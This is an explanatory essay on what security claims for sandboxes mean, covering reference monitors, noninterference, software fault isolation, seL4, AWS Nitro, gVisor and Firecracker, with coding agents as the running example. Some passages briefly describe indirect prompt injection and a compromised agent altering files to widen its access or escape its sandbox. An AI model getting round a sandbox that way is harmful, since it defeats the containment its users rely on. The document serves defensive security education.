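# Security guarantees for sandboxed untrusted code, and what targeted control tests can show

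## Sandboxes and the parts of a security claim

A sandbox is an execution environment that limits what the code inside it can read, change, use or contact. It lets people run untrusted code, code they treat as possibly hostile, whoever or whatever wrote it. NIST, the US standards institute, gives the Java applet as a widely used example in its glossary entry *Sandbox*. An applet is a small program that a web page loads into the visitor's browser, usually without access to the visitor's files or network.

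Researchers used the word "sandbox" loosely for years. *A systematic analysis of the science of sandboxing*, a survey of ten years of papers from five leading conferences, found 101 candidate papers. Of these, 49 used the term and 14 defined it clearly enough to classify. The survey defines a sandbox as "an encapsulation mechanism that is used to impose a security policy on software components". The policy is the list of what the code may and may not do, and the encapsulation mechanism enforces it.

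Untrusted code usually arrives faster than anyone could read it. A browser runs programs from nearly every page it opens. A cloud provider runs the programs of many customers, called tenants, on shared machines. A developer who installs one package of published code often receives dozens of others that it depends on. Language models are a newer source of untrusted code. A coding agent is a language model with tools for editing files and running commands, and it works largely by writing a program, running it and reading the result, so NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* describes such agents as executing arbitrary code by design. In all these cases, checking the code is too hard, so people run it inside a sandbox, which is simpler, and check the sandbox instead.

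### The kernel and five kinds of boundary

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. An ordinary program can compute within its own memory, but it cannot open a file or send data over a network by itself. To do either, it makes a system call, which is a request that the kernel carries out or refuses. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* describes this check as a mechanism that authorizes requests from subjects, such as users and processes, to perform operations on objects, such as files and network sockets. Many sandboxes work at the point where a program makes a system call, but they differ in what checks the request and in how many requests reach the host machine's kernel.

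Operating-system process rules restrict a program's process while it runs on the ordinary kernel. As Rutgers University's *Application Sandboxing* explains, the program has the same view of the system as any other but fewer permissions. A container is a group of processes that shares the host's kernel but has a restricted view of the system, such as its own tree of files. A user-space kernel, such as Google's gVisor, is a program that handles the confined code's system calls itself, so few reach the host kernel. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel and few emulated devices. Hostile code that takes over that kernel must still cross the virtual machine's boundary. In a language sandbox, the compiler or the runtime keeps a program's memory accesses and calls within a permitted region. Java applets ran this way, and so do programs in WebAssembly, a compact instruction format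 that browsers can execute.

One company may use several of these. InfoQ (2026) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs code for its claude.ai website in a short-lived gVisor container on its own infrastructure, where the code can't reach the user's files. Claude Code, its coding agent, runs on the developer's own machine because it works on the files there. Anthropic sandboxes it with process-level tools, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The categories overlap slightly, since bubblewrap builds its restricted view of the system from namespaces, a kernel feature that containers also use.

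### The reference monitor

The standard account of what such a boundary requires predates all of these products. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the work of a panel advising the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Some of these users would write their own programs. Commercial designers had guarded against accidents, but the panel asked what would stop a malicious user, someone with legitimate access who attacks the system from inside by programming it.

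Its answer was the reference monitor. Every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program goes through a check against a list of what the user behind that program may do. One can draw the list as a table with subjects down the side, objects along the top and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. Anderson called the hardware and software that perform the check the reference validation mechanism, and set three requirements for it:

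- It must always be invoked. If some group of programs skips the check, those programs become part of the security machinery and must meet the same requirements.
- It must be tamper-proof, since a mechanism that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely. Otherwise nobody can know that the first two requirements hold.

Anderson showed how protection failed on the HIS 635, a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own memory, but the program had to call the operating system to read or write a device, and most of GCOS III ran with that memory check suspended. The check was therefore not always invoked. If GCOS III as a whole is counted as the mechanism instead, the mechanism has between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. Several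 teams had already broken into it.

The requirements carry over to current sandboxes with little change, as the first one shows. A coding agent's own software can inspect each command before it starts, but NVIDIA notes that it cannot monitor what a second process does after the command launches it. Rules that the operating system enforces cover the second process too. Even then, what the check covers depends on where the designer put it. Anthropic states in its Claude Code documentation that the sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start, while the agent's built-in file and web tools run outside it under separate permission rules.

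Tampering is still a problem too. NVIDIA wants agents blocked from their own configuration files, even those inside the project they are working on, because some of those files define commands that run outside any sandbox. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the practical reason for keeping the protection mechanism small. Normal use does not exercise forbidden paths, so it does not reveal flaws in them. Someone has to inspect the mechanism line by line, which is feasible only for a small one. The Linux kernel, on which ordinary Linux containers rely, is many times larger than GCOS III was.

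Anderson stated explicitly that the reference monitor depends on correct identification of users, guards and locks to protect the machine, safe communication lines and working hardware. Even a perfect reference monitor's guarantee would hold only under these conditions.

### The four parts of a claim

This is why the word "secure" is hard to assess on its own. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, pointed out that different uses, environments and threats produce different models of a secure system. A checkable security claim has four parts: the property that should hold, the adversary against whom it holds, the assumptions under which it holds, and the evidence that it holds. Security engineers write down much of the first three as a threat model, which states what they are protecting, from whom, what abilities the attacker has, and which attacks are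 out of scope.

One example of a security claim is "code in this sandbox cannot send the project's files to the internet". The code here is the commands that a coding agent runs in a project directory on a developer's laptop. The agent is useful only if its commands can read the project's files, so the sandbox must give the code the data and still prevent its release. Saltzer and Schroeder called this problem confinement. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one such sandbox in Claude Code. Commands can read and write in the working directory but cannot modify files elsewhere. Their network traffic goes to a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that connects only to domains on an allowlist (a list of permitted destinations).

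This property can be read loosely or strictly. If the sandbox has an allowlist, "the internet" can only mean destinations that are not on the list, since the code can still send files to those that are. A rule against "sending" may block ordinary connections but still allow the lookups that turn a site's name into an address. Those lookups can carry data, so NVIDIA recommends restricting them to trusted servers. On the strictest reading, no information about the files gets out by any route, including covert channels, which are paths for information that nobody designed for communication, such as the timing of the program's activity. A sandbox working as designed can satisfy the loose reading and still fail the strict one.

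The next part of the claim is who is trying to send the files. Almost any network block will stop a faulty test script that uploads a crash report by mistake. The author of a malicious package is harder to stop, because that person intends the upload and can write code to look for a way round the block. Coding agents are also exposed to prompt injection, in which a model follows text from an outside source as if it were an instruction from its user. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) separates direct injection, where the person using the agent is the attacker, from indirect injection, where the attacker supplies a web page or other material that the agent reads. An indirect attacker gains the use of an agent that can read error messages and try again. The claim makes little sense against a direct attacker on a personal laptop, since the owner can copy the files or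 switch the sandbox off.

Specifying the adversary also makes it easier to prove that something "cannot" happen. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that preventing all unauthorized use is a negative requirement, and that proving it means showing that one has anticipated every possible threat. Nobody can do that for threats in general, but it may be possible for a named adversary with stated abilities.

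The largest assumption is usually the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the claim to hold. NIST's entry for *trusted computing base (TCB)* defines it as the totality of protection mechanisms responsible for enforcing a security policy, including firmware. On the laptop, it includes the processor, the kernel, the sandboxing tool, the proxy and the code that reads the settings. A serious flaw in any one of them can make the claim false, even if the rest work perfectly. If the developer moves the same commands into a microVM, the kernel inside the virtual machine does not have to be trustworthy, because the boundary lies beneath it. The software that runs the virtual machine now has to be trustworthy, and the proxy still does.

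A claim about the network also assumes that someone has switched the sandbox on, that nobody approves an unfamiliar domain when the agent's software prompts for approval, and that no program outside the sandbox later runs a file the confined code left in the project, because that program could send any data. The claim therefore depends partly on rules about writing files. Anthropic insists on combining file limits with network limits for a related reason: without file limits, a compromised agent could escape the sandbox and reach the network.

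Two developers could agree on all of this on very different grounds, such as a proof or a single trial in which an upload was blocked. *A systematic analysis of the science of sandboxing* recorded how researchers supported their claims and ranked the kinds of support, from proof at the top through mathematical analysis, benchmarks and case studies to argument alone at the bottom. Proof was rare. Six papers proved that a mechanism correctly enforced a fixed policy, and a few other proofs concerned data flow. In 29 papers, the researchers used one kind of experiment and argued for the rest, sometimes with reasoning that the survey summarizes as the sandbox being secure because its design is secure. Of 42 security claims with experimental support, 22 relied on data that was not public, so outsiders could not compare the results. Security validation showed no trend over the decade, though performance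 testing improved.

The survey recommends assurance cases, which are diagrams that break a claim into smaller claims and link each one to its evidence. These would at least show readers where evidence is missing. The software developer Willison (2026) complains that vendors of commercial products rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

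The running example concerns only one kind of security property. Saltzer and Schroeder sorted violations into unauthorized release of information, unauthorized modification, and unauthorized denial of use. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* calls the corresponding properties confidentiality, integrity and availability. A sandbox may protect one of these properties but not another.

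If the claim about the project's files is true, it gives them confidentiality but not integrity, since the confined code has permission to write in the project and could corrupt or delete every file there. Files elsewhere on the laptop have roughly the opposite protection. According to Anthropic, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can by default write only to the working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added, but blocking reads from the rest of the user's home directory takes a further setting. Without that setting, a command may be able to read a password file that it can't change, so the file's integrity is protected but its confidentiality depends on the network limits alone. NVIDIA accepts much the same tradeoff when it calls limits on network access and on writing mandatory, but limits on reading outside the workspace only recommended.

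Users of Claude Code can also turn off the file limits and keep the network limits. This gives up protection for integrity and can also put confidentiality at risk. Anthropic warns that a command could alter files that later commands run or read, and so widen its own access the next time. Rules about files and domains may not protect availability, since a program can follow them and still fill the disk or occupy the processor for hours. That is a nuisance on a laptop but a serious failure for a cloud provider whose other tenants need the machine.

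People disagree about what justifies calling a sandbox secure. Some require a mathematical proof that the named property follows from a precise description of the system and its assumptions. Others look for a small attack surface, meaning that the confined code can reach the trusted computing base only through a few simple interfaces, and judge it under a stated threat model. A more practical group accepts a passed suite of control tests, each of which attempts one forbidden action and records whether the sandbox stopped it. Some who work on software agents hold that isolating the code is never sufficient, and that nobody should say "secure" unless everything the code's output and permissions can reach is also controlled.

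## The view that a guarantee is a proof

Researchers in formal methods, the field that proves theorems about programs, hold that only a proof should be called a guarantee. They argue that an attacker can submit any program to a sandbox, including ones that no tester would think of writing. A claim like "no program in this sandbox can write outside its own memory" therefore covers infinitely many programs, while testing covers only the programs somebody ran. A proof can cover every possible program at once, much as a few lines of algebra can prove a fact about every even number.

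Some cloud providers now argue the same way. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (2026), a post for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Saidi contrasts testing, which checks a subset of a system's states and inputs, with formal verification, which shows that a property holds for all of them. Strictly, the proof covers all states of a formal model of the system, and much of the debate about proofs is over how well such models match real machines.

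Proponents also value proofs because they make assumptions explicit. They write large proofs in a proof assistant, a program that checks each step against the rules of logic and rejects any step that lacks a premise. If the argument depends on the compiler translating the program correctly, the proof has to include that as a premise, and a reader who doubts the compiler knows which premise to challenge. An engineer who argues that a sandbox is secure because its design is secure gives that reader far fewer premises to examine.

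### What a monitor can enforce

There is also a theoretical reason to want more than a sandbox that watches its program closely. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked which policies a mechanism can enforce if it can only follow a program's steps and stop the program before a step that would break the policy. Reference monitors, firewalls and most other operating-system protections work this way. Such a monitor has information only about the current run so far, not about what the program will do later or what it would have done with different data.

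Schneider represented a program by the set of all runs it can produce, and defined a policy as any yes-or-no test on such sets. He then showed that a monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions:

- The policy must come down to a test on single runs. The program satisfies the policy exactly when each of its runs passes the test, whatever the other runs look like.
- If a finite run fails the test, every continuation of it fails too. The program might stop at that point, so the monitor can't wait for a later step to put things right.
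- If a run fails, some finite beginning of it already fails. Otherwise the monitor would never have a moment at which to act.

Computer scientists call policies of this kind safety properties. Informally, a safety property requires that some bad thing, which would occur at an identifiable step, never happens. Every policy that a monitor can enforce is a safety property, but Schneider noted that some safety properties cannot be enforced by any monitor.

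His first example is a rule that a program may not send a message after it has read a file. The monitor for this rule needs two states. It starts in "no file read yet", moves to "file read" at the first read, and from then on stops the program if it tries to send. Access control is also a safety property, because the forbidden operation marks the bad step. Whether availability is a safety property depends on the wording. "No user waits more than ten seconds" is one, but "no user waits forever" is not, because after any finite wait the user might still get access.

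Information flow fails the first condition. Whether a run reveals a secret depends on what the program would have done if the secret had been different, so it can't be determined from that run alone. Suppose a program may print either 0 or 1 whatever the value of a secret bit, so that an observer learns nothing about the bit from the output. If we remove every run in which the printed digit differs from the secret bit, the program now prints the secret, even though each remaining run was acceptable before. Removing runs cannot violate a safety property, because it cannot introduce a bad step.

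A monitor can still stop some leaks. A sandbox that blocks all output stops them all, and the rule against sending after reading stops one obvious kind. But as Schneider pointed out, monitors said to prevent information flow actually enforce a stricter policy, one that implies there is no leak. That strictness can block useful work. Under the send-after-read rule, a coding agent that had opened one source file could no longer download a package. The result also doesn't rule out proof, since a compiler or theorem prover examines the program's text and can analyze all of its runs. In 2000, Schneider left open how much extra power that gives.

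With untrusted code, nobody has the program in advance, so the usual approach is to prove a theorem about the sandbox that holds for any program run inside it.

### Noninterference

A proof that nothing leaks requires a definition of a leak. Goguen and Meseguer supplied the standard one in 1982. In the notation of Purdue University's lecture slides *Noninterference*, a system has states, users and commands, and starts in state s₀. The function do(s, u, c) gives the state that follows when user u issues command c in state s. The function out(s, u) gives what user u sees in state s.

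Let w be any sequence of commands, each labelled with the user who issued it, and write [w] for the state the system reaches from s₀ after executing w. For a group of users G, let P(w) be the same sequence with every command from G deleted. Then G does not interfere with another group H if

out([w], u) = out([P(w)], u) for every sequence w and every user u in H.

In words, the users in H always see exactly what they would have seen if the users in G had done nothing. SRI, the research institute whose computer scientists developed the theory, says that one security domain doesn't interfere with another if none of the first domain's actions can influence what the second later sees.

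Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* illustrates a violation with two tiny machines. Each has a private register, which is a small storage cell that the observer can't see, and a public register, which the observer can. Both machines run the same program, which puts 1 in the public register if the private register holds 1. With values filled in, the runs look like this:

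| | Private register | Public register before | Public register after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run B | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Neither run looks suspicious by itself. In run A the program does not write to the public register, and in run B it does, but it has permission to. Only comparing the runs shows that the public register now reveals the private one. Goguen and Meseguer's definition leads to the same conclusion. Suppose both registers start at 0, and let w be "the owner sets the private register to 1, then the program runs". Deleting the owner's command from w leaves "the program runs". The observer sees 1 after w and 0 after the shortened sequence, so the owner interferes with the observer.

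The strictest reading of "code in this sandbox cannot send the project's files to the internet" is noninterference, which is often too strict to be useful. Purdue University's *Noninterference and nondeducability* discusses a password check, where the answer "accepted" or "rejected" depends on a secret and so violates noninterference every time somebody logs in. The usual fix is declassification, a list of flows that the policy permits even though they depend on a secret. According to the same slides, writing such lists is too much work for programmers on large programs. For a coding agent the list would be long, because people use the agent to produce output that depends on their files. A proof of noninterference "except for permitted flows" then protects a user about as much as the list of exceptions allows.

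The definition also shows that a proof leaves some of its assumptions implicit. Purdue University lists one such assumption of the model, that users get information only through outputs. If the function out omits how long a command takes, a program can leak data through its timing and still satisfy the definition. The proof assistant won't report an error, because the proof neither states nor needs a premise about time. Readers therefore have to check the model's definitions as well as the listed premises.

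### Software fault isolation

A complete proof is easiest to follow for memory. In *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation*, Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues (1993) wanted to let a large program, such as a database, run extension modules written by outsiders without letting a faulty module corrupt the rest. Separate processes would have worked, but calls between them were slow. They instead kept everything in one process and rewrote each module's machine code so that it could write only to its own region of memory.

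They chose regions in which all addresses begin with the same bits. Before each write whose address nobody can check in advance, the compiler inserts two instructions that force the address to begin with those bits. Take a region that starts at 0x40000000 and is 2^24 bytes long. In hexadecimal, each digit stands for four bits, so the last six digits give a position inside the region and the first two, 40, identify the region. Suppose the module tries to write to 0x7FFF1234, which lies far outside:

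1. The first instruction clears the top eight bits: 0x7FFF1234 AND 0x00FFFFFF = 0x00FF1234.
2. The second instruction sets them to the region's own bits: 0x00FF1234 OR 0x40000000 = 0x40FF1234.

The write goes to 0x40FF1234, inside the region. For any address the module supplies, the first step leaves a number between 0 and 0x00FFFFFF, and the second moves it into the range 0x40000000 to 0x40FFFFFF, which is the region.

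That argument covers code that executes both instructions, but hostile code could try to jump past them. Wahbe and colleagues therefore made every such write take its address from a dedicated register that only the inserted instructions may change. If the module jumps straight to the write, the register still holds the last masked address, which is inside the region. If it jumps to the second instruction, that instruction sets bits that already have the right value. Jumps go through the same masking, and code and data have separate regions, so the module can't overwrite its own instructions to remove the checks.

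A separate program, the verifier, checks all this when the module loads and rejects any module it can't confirm. This shrinks the trusted computing base considerably, because only the verifier has to be correct. The compiler is a large program, and a bug in it might leave out a masking step, but the verifier would catch the omission.

An optimization in the same paper adds assumptions to the guarantee. Many write instructions add a small fixed offset to a register, up to 64 kilobytes in either direction on one of the processors the researchers used. Masking the sum takes an additional instruction, so they masked only the register. The final address can then fall slightly outside the region, so they left the memory pages on either side unmapped, which makes the hardware stop any access there. The guarantee still holds, but it now depends on the page tables and the hardware as well as on arithmetic.

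The researchers could therefore prove that the module never writes or jumps outside its regions except through the entry points provided for it. The masking redirects a stray write into the module's own data, which it may damage, without detecting the mistake. The basic version also lets the module read the rest of the program's memory. *Principles and Implementation Techniques of Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Tan, 2017), a survey of the technique, lists this as integrity-only isolation. Wahbe and colleagues could confine reads too, but this slowed programs further. On their two test machines, confining writes and jumps slowed programs by an average of 4.3%. Adding reads raised the average to 21.8% on one machine and 17.6% on the other.

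The larger gap is in the system calls a module may make. A module that could make them directly might delete files that the rest of the program needs, without writing outside its region. Wahbe and colleagues sent these calls to trusted code that checks whether each one is safe. The masking argument does not prove that those checks are correct. If they allow a module to open a network connection, the module can send out everything it can read, even though the theorem about writes still holds.

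### From a few instructions to a whole kernel

A kernel is harder to verify because it must correctly handle thousands of combinations of requests, including the ones that make masking insufficient. The landmark case is seL4, a microkernel, which keeps only the functions that need full control of the hardware and leaves drivers and file systems to ordinary programs. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, Klein and colleagues (2009) proved functional correctness, meaning that an abstract specification allows everything the kernel's C code can do. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. The proof took around 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and about 20 person-years. Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware were correct.

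A kernel can be functionally correct and still insecure, because its specification might let one program read another's memory. In *seL4: From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement*, Murray and colleagues (2013) proved a form of noninterference for the kernel's C code, by then 8,830 lines. They had to change parts of seL4 and specify how an operator must configure it. They again assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the startup code and the hardware were correct, and they discussed covert channels that the proof leaves out. "seL4 is proved secure" therefore means that, under these assumptions and in this configuration, programs in separate partitions can't learn about each other by any route that the model includes.

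Both proofs meet Anderson's third requirement for a reference monitor, complete analysis. Such analysis was hopeless for GCOS III but is feasible for a kernel of under 10,000 lines, if only with a great deal of work.

Other researchers brought these methods to WebAssembly. A compiler bug that drops one memory check can break a WebAssembly sandbox, so the compiler belongs to the trusted computing base unless something else catches its mistakes. Like the 1993 verifier, VeriWasm, which Johnson and colleagues presented in 2021, examines the finished machine code and accepts it only if the checks are in place. The researchers proved that the analysis is sound, meaning it never accepts code that breaks memory isolation, and the cloud company Fastly deployed it. With vWasm (2022), Bosamiya and colleagues instead verified the compiler, with a machine-checked proof that all the code it produces stays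 inside the sandbox.

Neither result covers what happens when a WebAssembly program asks to open a file or a network connection, because the runtime, which is outside the sandbox, carries out the request. In 2023, Johnson and colleagues presented WaVe, a verified runtime. They proved that its handling of these requests preserves memory safety and keeps each program away from files and network resources it has no right to use. This closes much of the gap that masking leaves open, but the theorem depends on an accurate description of what each operating system call does. It also takes the permissions as given, so a correct runtime will still connect to the wrong server if a user permits it.

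### Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine

The most prominent recent industrial proof concerns AWS's virtual machines. A cloud server runs several customers' virtual machines at once, and a program called a hypervisor must keep them isolated from each other. AWS's hypervisor also contained device drivers and business logic, and nobody had designed it for verification, so engineers moved the isolation work into a small new component, the Nitro Isolation Engine. AWS now runs it on all its servers with Graviton5 processors.

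The design follows an idea that Amazon Science traces to John Rushby, who in 1981 described a separation kernel, a minimal component that enforces isolation but does not decide what to isolate. The old hypervisor still creates virtual machines, allocates resources and schedules work, but it no longer has its privileges. For any operation that touches a customer's memory or processor state, it must make a hypercall to the Isolation Engine, which checks the request first. A hypercall is to a hypervisor roughly what a system call is to a kernel.

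The engineers wrote the engine in a subset of Rust, a programming language whose rules prevent many memory errors. The subset leaves out some advanced features that would have made proofs harder. For each operation they verified, the engineers then wrote a contract in Isabelle/HOL with a precondition, which must hold before the operation, and a postcondition, which must hold after it. One contract covers a virtual processor's request to switch itself on. Since the processor must already be on to make the request, the engine has to return a specific error code and leave everything else unchanged. The proof shows that, from every state that satisfies the precondition, the code finishes without crashes or memory errors and satisfies the postcondition.

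A second group of theorems deals with isolation. Chong, Dockins and colleagues (2026) describe a confidentiality theorem in the style of noninterference in the abstract of a conference talk about the engine. If an observer can't tell two states of the system apart before a step, the observer can't tell them apart after it either, except through permitted declassification. Their integrity theorem is that operations on one virtual machine don't affect another's private state. PLDI's *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (2026), a page for a tutorial on the proof, states more plainly that confidentiality holds with respect to a particular definition of an observer. As with Goguen and Meseguer's outputs, the theorem doesn't cover anything that the definition leaves out of the observer's view.

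AWS statements differ on how much of the engine these theorems cover. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, a message to a mailing list for researchers, reported about 260,000 lines of models and proofs and stated that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations". By 2026 the total had grown to about 330,000 lines, but the coverage described was narrower. Saidi says the verification covers only the hypercalls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. Chong and colleagues add power management, some utility calls and part of the handling of aborts, which are events where the processor can't complete a memory access. They list as future work the management of devices on the PCI bus, such as network cards, and of the virtual interrupt controller. This omission is substantial for anyone relying on the theorem for the whole engine, because the engine also controls access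 to input and output devices.

AWS's presentations to customers omit most of these limits. Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, a slide deck for a conference on confidential computing, claims "no unauthorized information flow between VMs" without listing the operations the proof covers or its assumptions. Saidi mentions some assumptions, including a correct Rust compiler and correct hardware, and refers readers to a white paper for the rest. Saidi also calls Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor, but in 2021 Columbia Engineering called SeKVM, a system from its own researchers, the first formally verified system for cloud computing. Amazon Science's narrower claim that Nitro is the first formally verified hypervisor deployed in a commercial cloud is easier to reconcile with SeKVM.

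Outsiders can't yet check the result. AWS has published its general proof library, but Saidi describes third-party access to the engine's source code and proofs as a plan. Wilson's slides list four items under independent validation. Three are AWS's own white papers and its terms of service, and the fourth is a 2023 review by the security firm NCC Group, done before AWS launched the engine. The proof assistant would have rejected a faulty step, but somebody outside AWS still needs to read the specifications and judge whether they express what customers mean by isolation.

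At least one of AWS's proof claims is easier to evaluate because it specifies the code, the property and the range of inputs it covers. *The components of the Nitro System* describes a proof about the Nitro Controller, which receives management commands over the network. The claim is that the code that parses these messages has no memory safety errors for any configuration file and any network input. It doesn't suggest that the whole controller is secure.

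### Cost and narrow scope

Critics object that proofs take too much work and cover too little. Most teams can't spend twenty person-years verifying fewer than 10,000 lines of C, and few companies could fund 330,000 lines of proof about one component. Amazon Science itself describes the project as on the edge of what is possible, even for a relatively simple separation kernel. Proofs also need ongoing maintenance because code changes can break them, and AWS has committed to maintaining its proofs as it adds features. This helps explain why the ten-year survey of sandboxing research found so few proofs. Most sandboxes also run on kernels with millions of lines of unverified code.

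AI agents may reduce the work that proofs require. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) applies them to verifying xv6, a simple Unix-like kernel for teaching, and *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) applies them to software verification more generally. Proof is a promising use for such agents because the proof assistant rejects a wrong step no matter who wrote it. People can use an agent's proof without trusting the agent, provided they have read the statement that it proves. But if the agent also writes the specification, it may prove a property nobody needed, and the proof assistant will still accept the proof.

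On scope, proponents reply that one has to verify only the parts that could break the property. A good design makes those parts few, so the rest of a large system can remain unverified. In software fault isolation, the compiler can have bugs as long as the verifier is correct. On seL4, a driver can fail without exposing the memory of programs in other partitions, if the operator has configured the system as the proof requires. AWS's old hypervisor is still complex, but a bug in its business logic can no longer give it direct access to a customer's memory, because the request must pass through the Isolation Engine.

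This is a good reply when the core controls everything the property depends on. Memory isolation often qualifies, since every access passes through a few mechanisms that the core can control. Availability is harder because the old Nitro hypervisor still does the scheduling, so a fault there could presumably leave a customer's machine without processor time. AWS does not list availability among the properties it has verified. Leaks through shared hardware can also fall outside the core. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes a design that addresses these leaks by never letting two customers share certain caches or processor threads.

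A verified kernel would only partly support the laptop claim about project files. It could ensure that the agent's commands reach the network only through the proxy, but the claim would still depend on the proxy's code and the allowlist. Someone could in principle verify the proxy's code too, but the agent could still send the project to a permitted site without violating any proved property.

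## The view that a guarantee is a small attack surface under a stated threat model

Engineers who build isolation for cloud services can rarely wait for a full proof. They have to run ordinary Linux programs, usually on an unverified kernel, at a price customers will pay. Instead, they state a threat model, reduce the code that a hostile program can reach, and add further barriers in case that code fails. They accept that the reachable code may still have flaws, but claim that it probably has fewer and that an attacker should need to exploit more than one.

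gVisor (2019) assumes that someone with enough time and resources might break any boundary, so it aims to make every layer take as much time and as many resources to break as possible. Under the principles gVisor (2020) lists for doing this, components should trust each other as little as possible, hold only the permissions they need, and expose as little of the host as they can, and default settings should be safe. gVisor's *Safe Ride into the Dangerzone* (2024) states that the smaller a container's attack surface is, the more secure the system is.

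AWS came to a similar design through a business problem. AWS Lambda runs short programs, called functions, that customers upload. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) explain in *Firecracker* that AWS at first used containers to separate one customer's functions from each other, and virtual machines to separate customers. It wanted to put functions from many customers on the same server, perhaps 8,000 functions if each used 128 megabytes of memory. The engineers could set a number for memory overhead, initially 10%, but isolation remained "stubbornly qualitative".

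Neither containers nor conventional virtual machines suited AWS. A container's security depends on blocking system calls, but blocking them breaks programs. A trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224. A virtual machine avoids this conflict because it has its own kernel. But QEMU, the program that usually emulates a virtual machine's hardware, has over 1.4 million lines of code and can need up to 270 different system calls. AWS replaced QEMU with Firecracker, which has about 50,000 lines of Rust. QEMU supports more than 40 devices, while Firecracker emulates only a disk, a network card, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller. The keyboard controller takes fewer than 50 lines and the disk about 1,400.

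Firecracker's trusted computing base is still large. It includes KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines, which adds 120,000 lines of code. Firecracker also relies on the host's kernel for scheduling and memory management. Agache and colleagues accept this because those parts of Linux have had years of heavy use and AWS's operators know how to run them. So "small" here describes the code that a hostile program can reach, which may be a small fraction of the code that has to be correct.

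### One file read through three boundaries

Suppose untrusted code has a project file open and makes the system call "read" to get its contents.

When a program in a container makes a system call, the processor switches straight to the host's kernel. Many containers have a seccomp filter, a list of permitted system calls that the kernel checks first. Filters allow "read" because nearly every program needs it. The host kernel's file-system code then finds the data and copies it into the program's memory. The same kernel also enforces the container's restricted view of the system. An escape requires either an exploitable flaw in the part of the kernel that the filter leaves reachable, or a mistake by the container runtime, the program that sets up the restricted view.

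In gVisor, a component called the Platform redirects the call to the Sentry, a kernel that runs as an ordinary process on the host. gVisor's *Security Model* states that no system call passes directly through to the host. The Sentry has its own version of "read", written in Go, which is unlikely to share the Linux version's flaws. If the data is in a host file, the Sentry makes its own "read" call, with its own arguments, on a file that a separate process, the Gofer, has opened for it. Unless the operator's settings allow it, the Sentry can't open host files or create host network sockets. An attacker would therefore have to take over the Sentry through a flaw in its code, and then find a second flaw, in the host kernel or the Gofer, that they can trigger with the Sentry's remaining permissions. gVisor also uses system-call filters and virtualization, but as extra layers behind the Sentry.

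In a Firecracker microVM, the call goes to the guest kernel, the Linux kernel inside the virtual machine. If that kernel already has the data in memory, it answers the call without involving the host. Otherwise it turns the call into a request for a numbered block on its virtual disk. KVM hands control to the Firecracker process, which reads the block from a disk image on the host and passes it back. Firecracker offers the guest a plain disk instead of a shared folder because file systems are large and complex, and with a plain disk the host doesn't have to interpret the guest's files.

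An attacker who controls the guest kernel has two main routes to the host. One is a flaw in Firecracker's device code, which could give the attacker control of the Firecracker process. Before the guest starts, a wrapper called the jailer puts that process in a further sandbox with an almost empty file tree and few privileges. In the 2020 version, the jailer's filter allowed only 24 system calls. The other route is a flaw in KVM, which would put the attacker directly in the host kernel.

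| Boundary | What answers the call | What must fail for an escape |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Host kernel | The host kernel or the container runtime |
| gVisor | Sentry | The Sentry, and then the host kernel or the Gofer |
| Firecracker | Guest kernel, then Firecracker if the data is on disk | Firecracker and then its jail, or KVM alone |

Layers help most when they fail independently. If an attacker has a 1 in 10 chance of breaking each of two layers, the chance of breaking both is 1 in 100 if the layers are independent, but 1 in 10 if the same weakness opens both. The Sentry's code is separate from the Linux kernel's and in a different language, which is a reason to expect the two to fail somewhat independently. Firecracker's jail is a second layer against a flaw in Firecracker, but it doesn't protect against a flaw in KVM, because KVM is part of the host kernel, which enforces the jail's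 limits.

### What the threat models leave out

Reducing the attack surface protects only against attacks in the threat model, and gVisor's developers say that "a sandbox is not a substitute for a secure architecture". gVisor's threat model focuses on flaws in the host's system-call interface, which its developers call the most common form of exploit. They leave protection against hardware attacks to the host and the processor, and rely on the host's resource limits to stop code from using up memory or processor time. They also leave network policy to the operator, since code in gVisor can make network connections as it could in a container. If a developer wants to keep project files off the internet, someone still has to block network access, though gVisor makes it harder for the code to tamper with that block.

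Lambda has a wider threat model because its customers share hardware. Agache and colleagues also wanted to protect against information disclosure and covert channels, and they recommend host settings to guard against leaks between microVMs through the processor. They leave it to whoever runs the servers to deal with leaks through power use and temperature.

MITRE, a US research organization, says in its guidance for designers of embedded devices that people generally consider containers weaker isolation than virtual machines, because a kernel typically has a larger attack surface than a hypervisor. It adds that designers can combine the two. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published practical guidance on containers in February 2024. According to LexisNexis (2024), it covers how to build container images from trusted software only, run them securely, protect the data they can reach,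 and judge what a cloud provider should supply.

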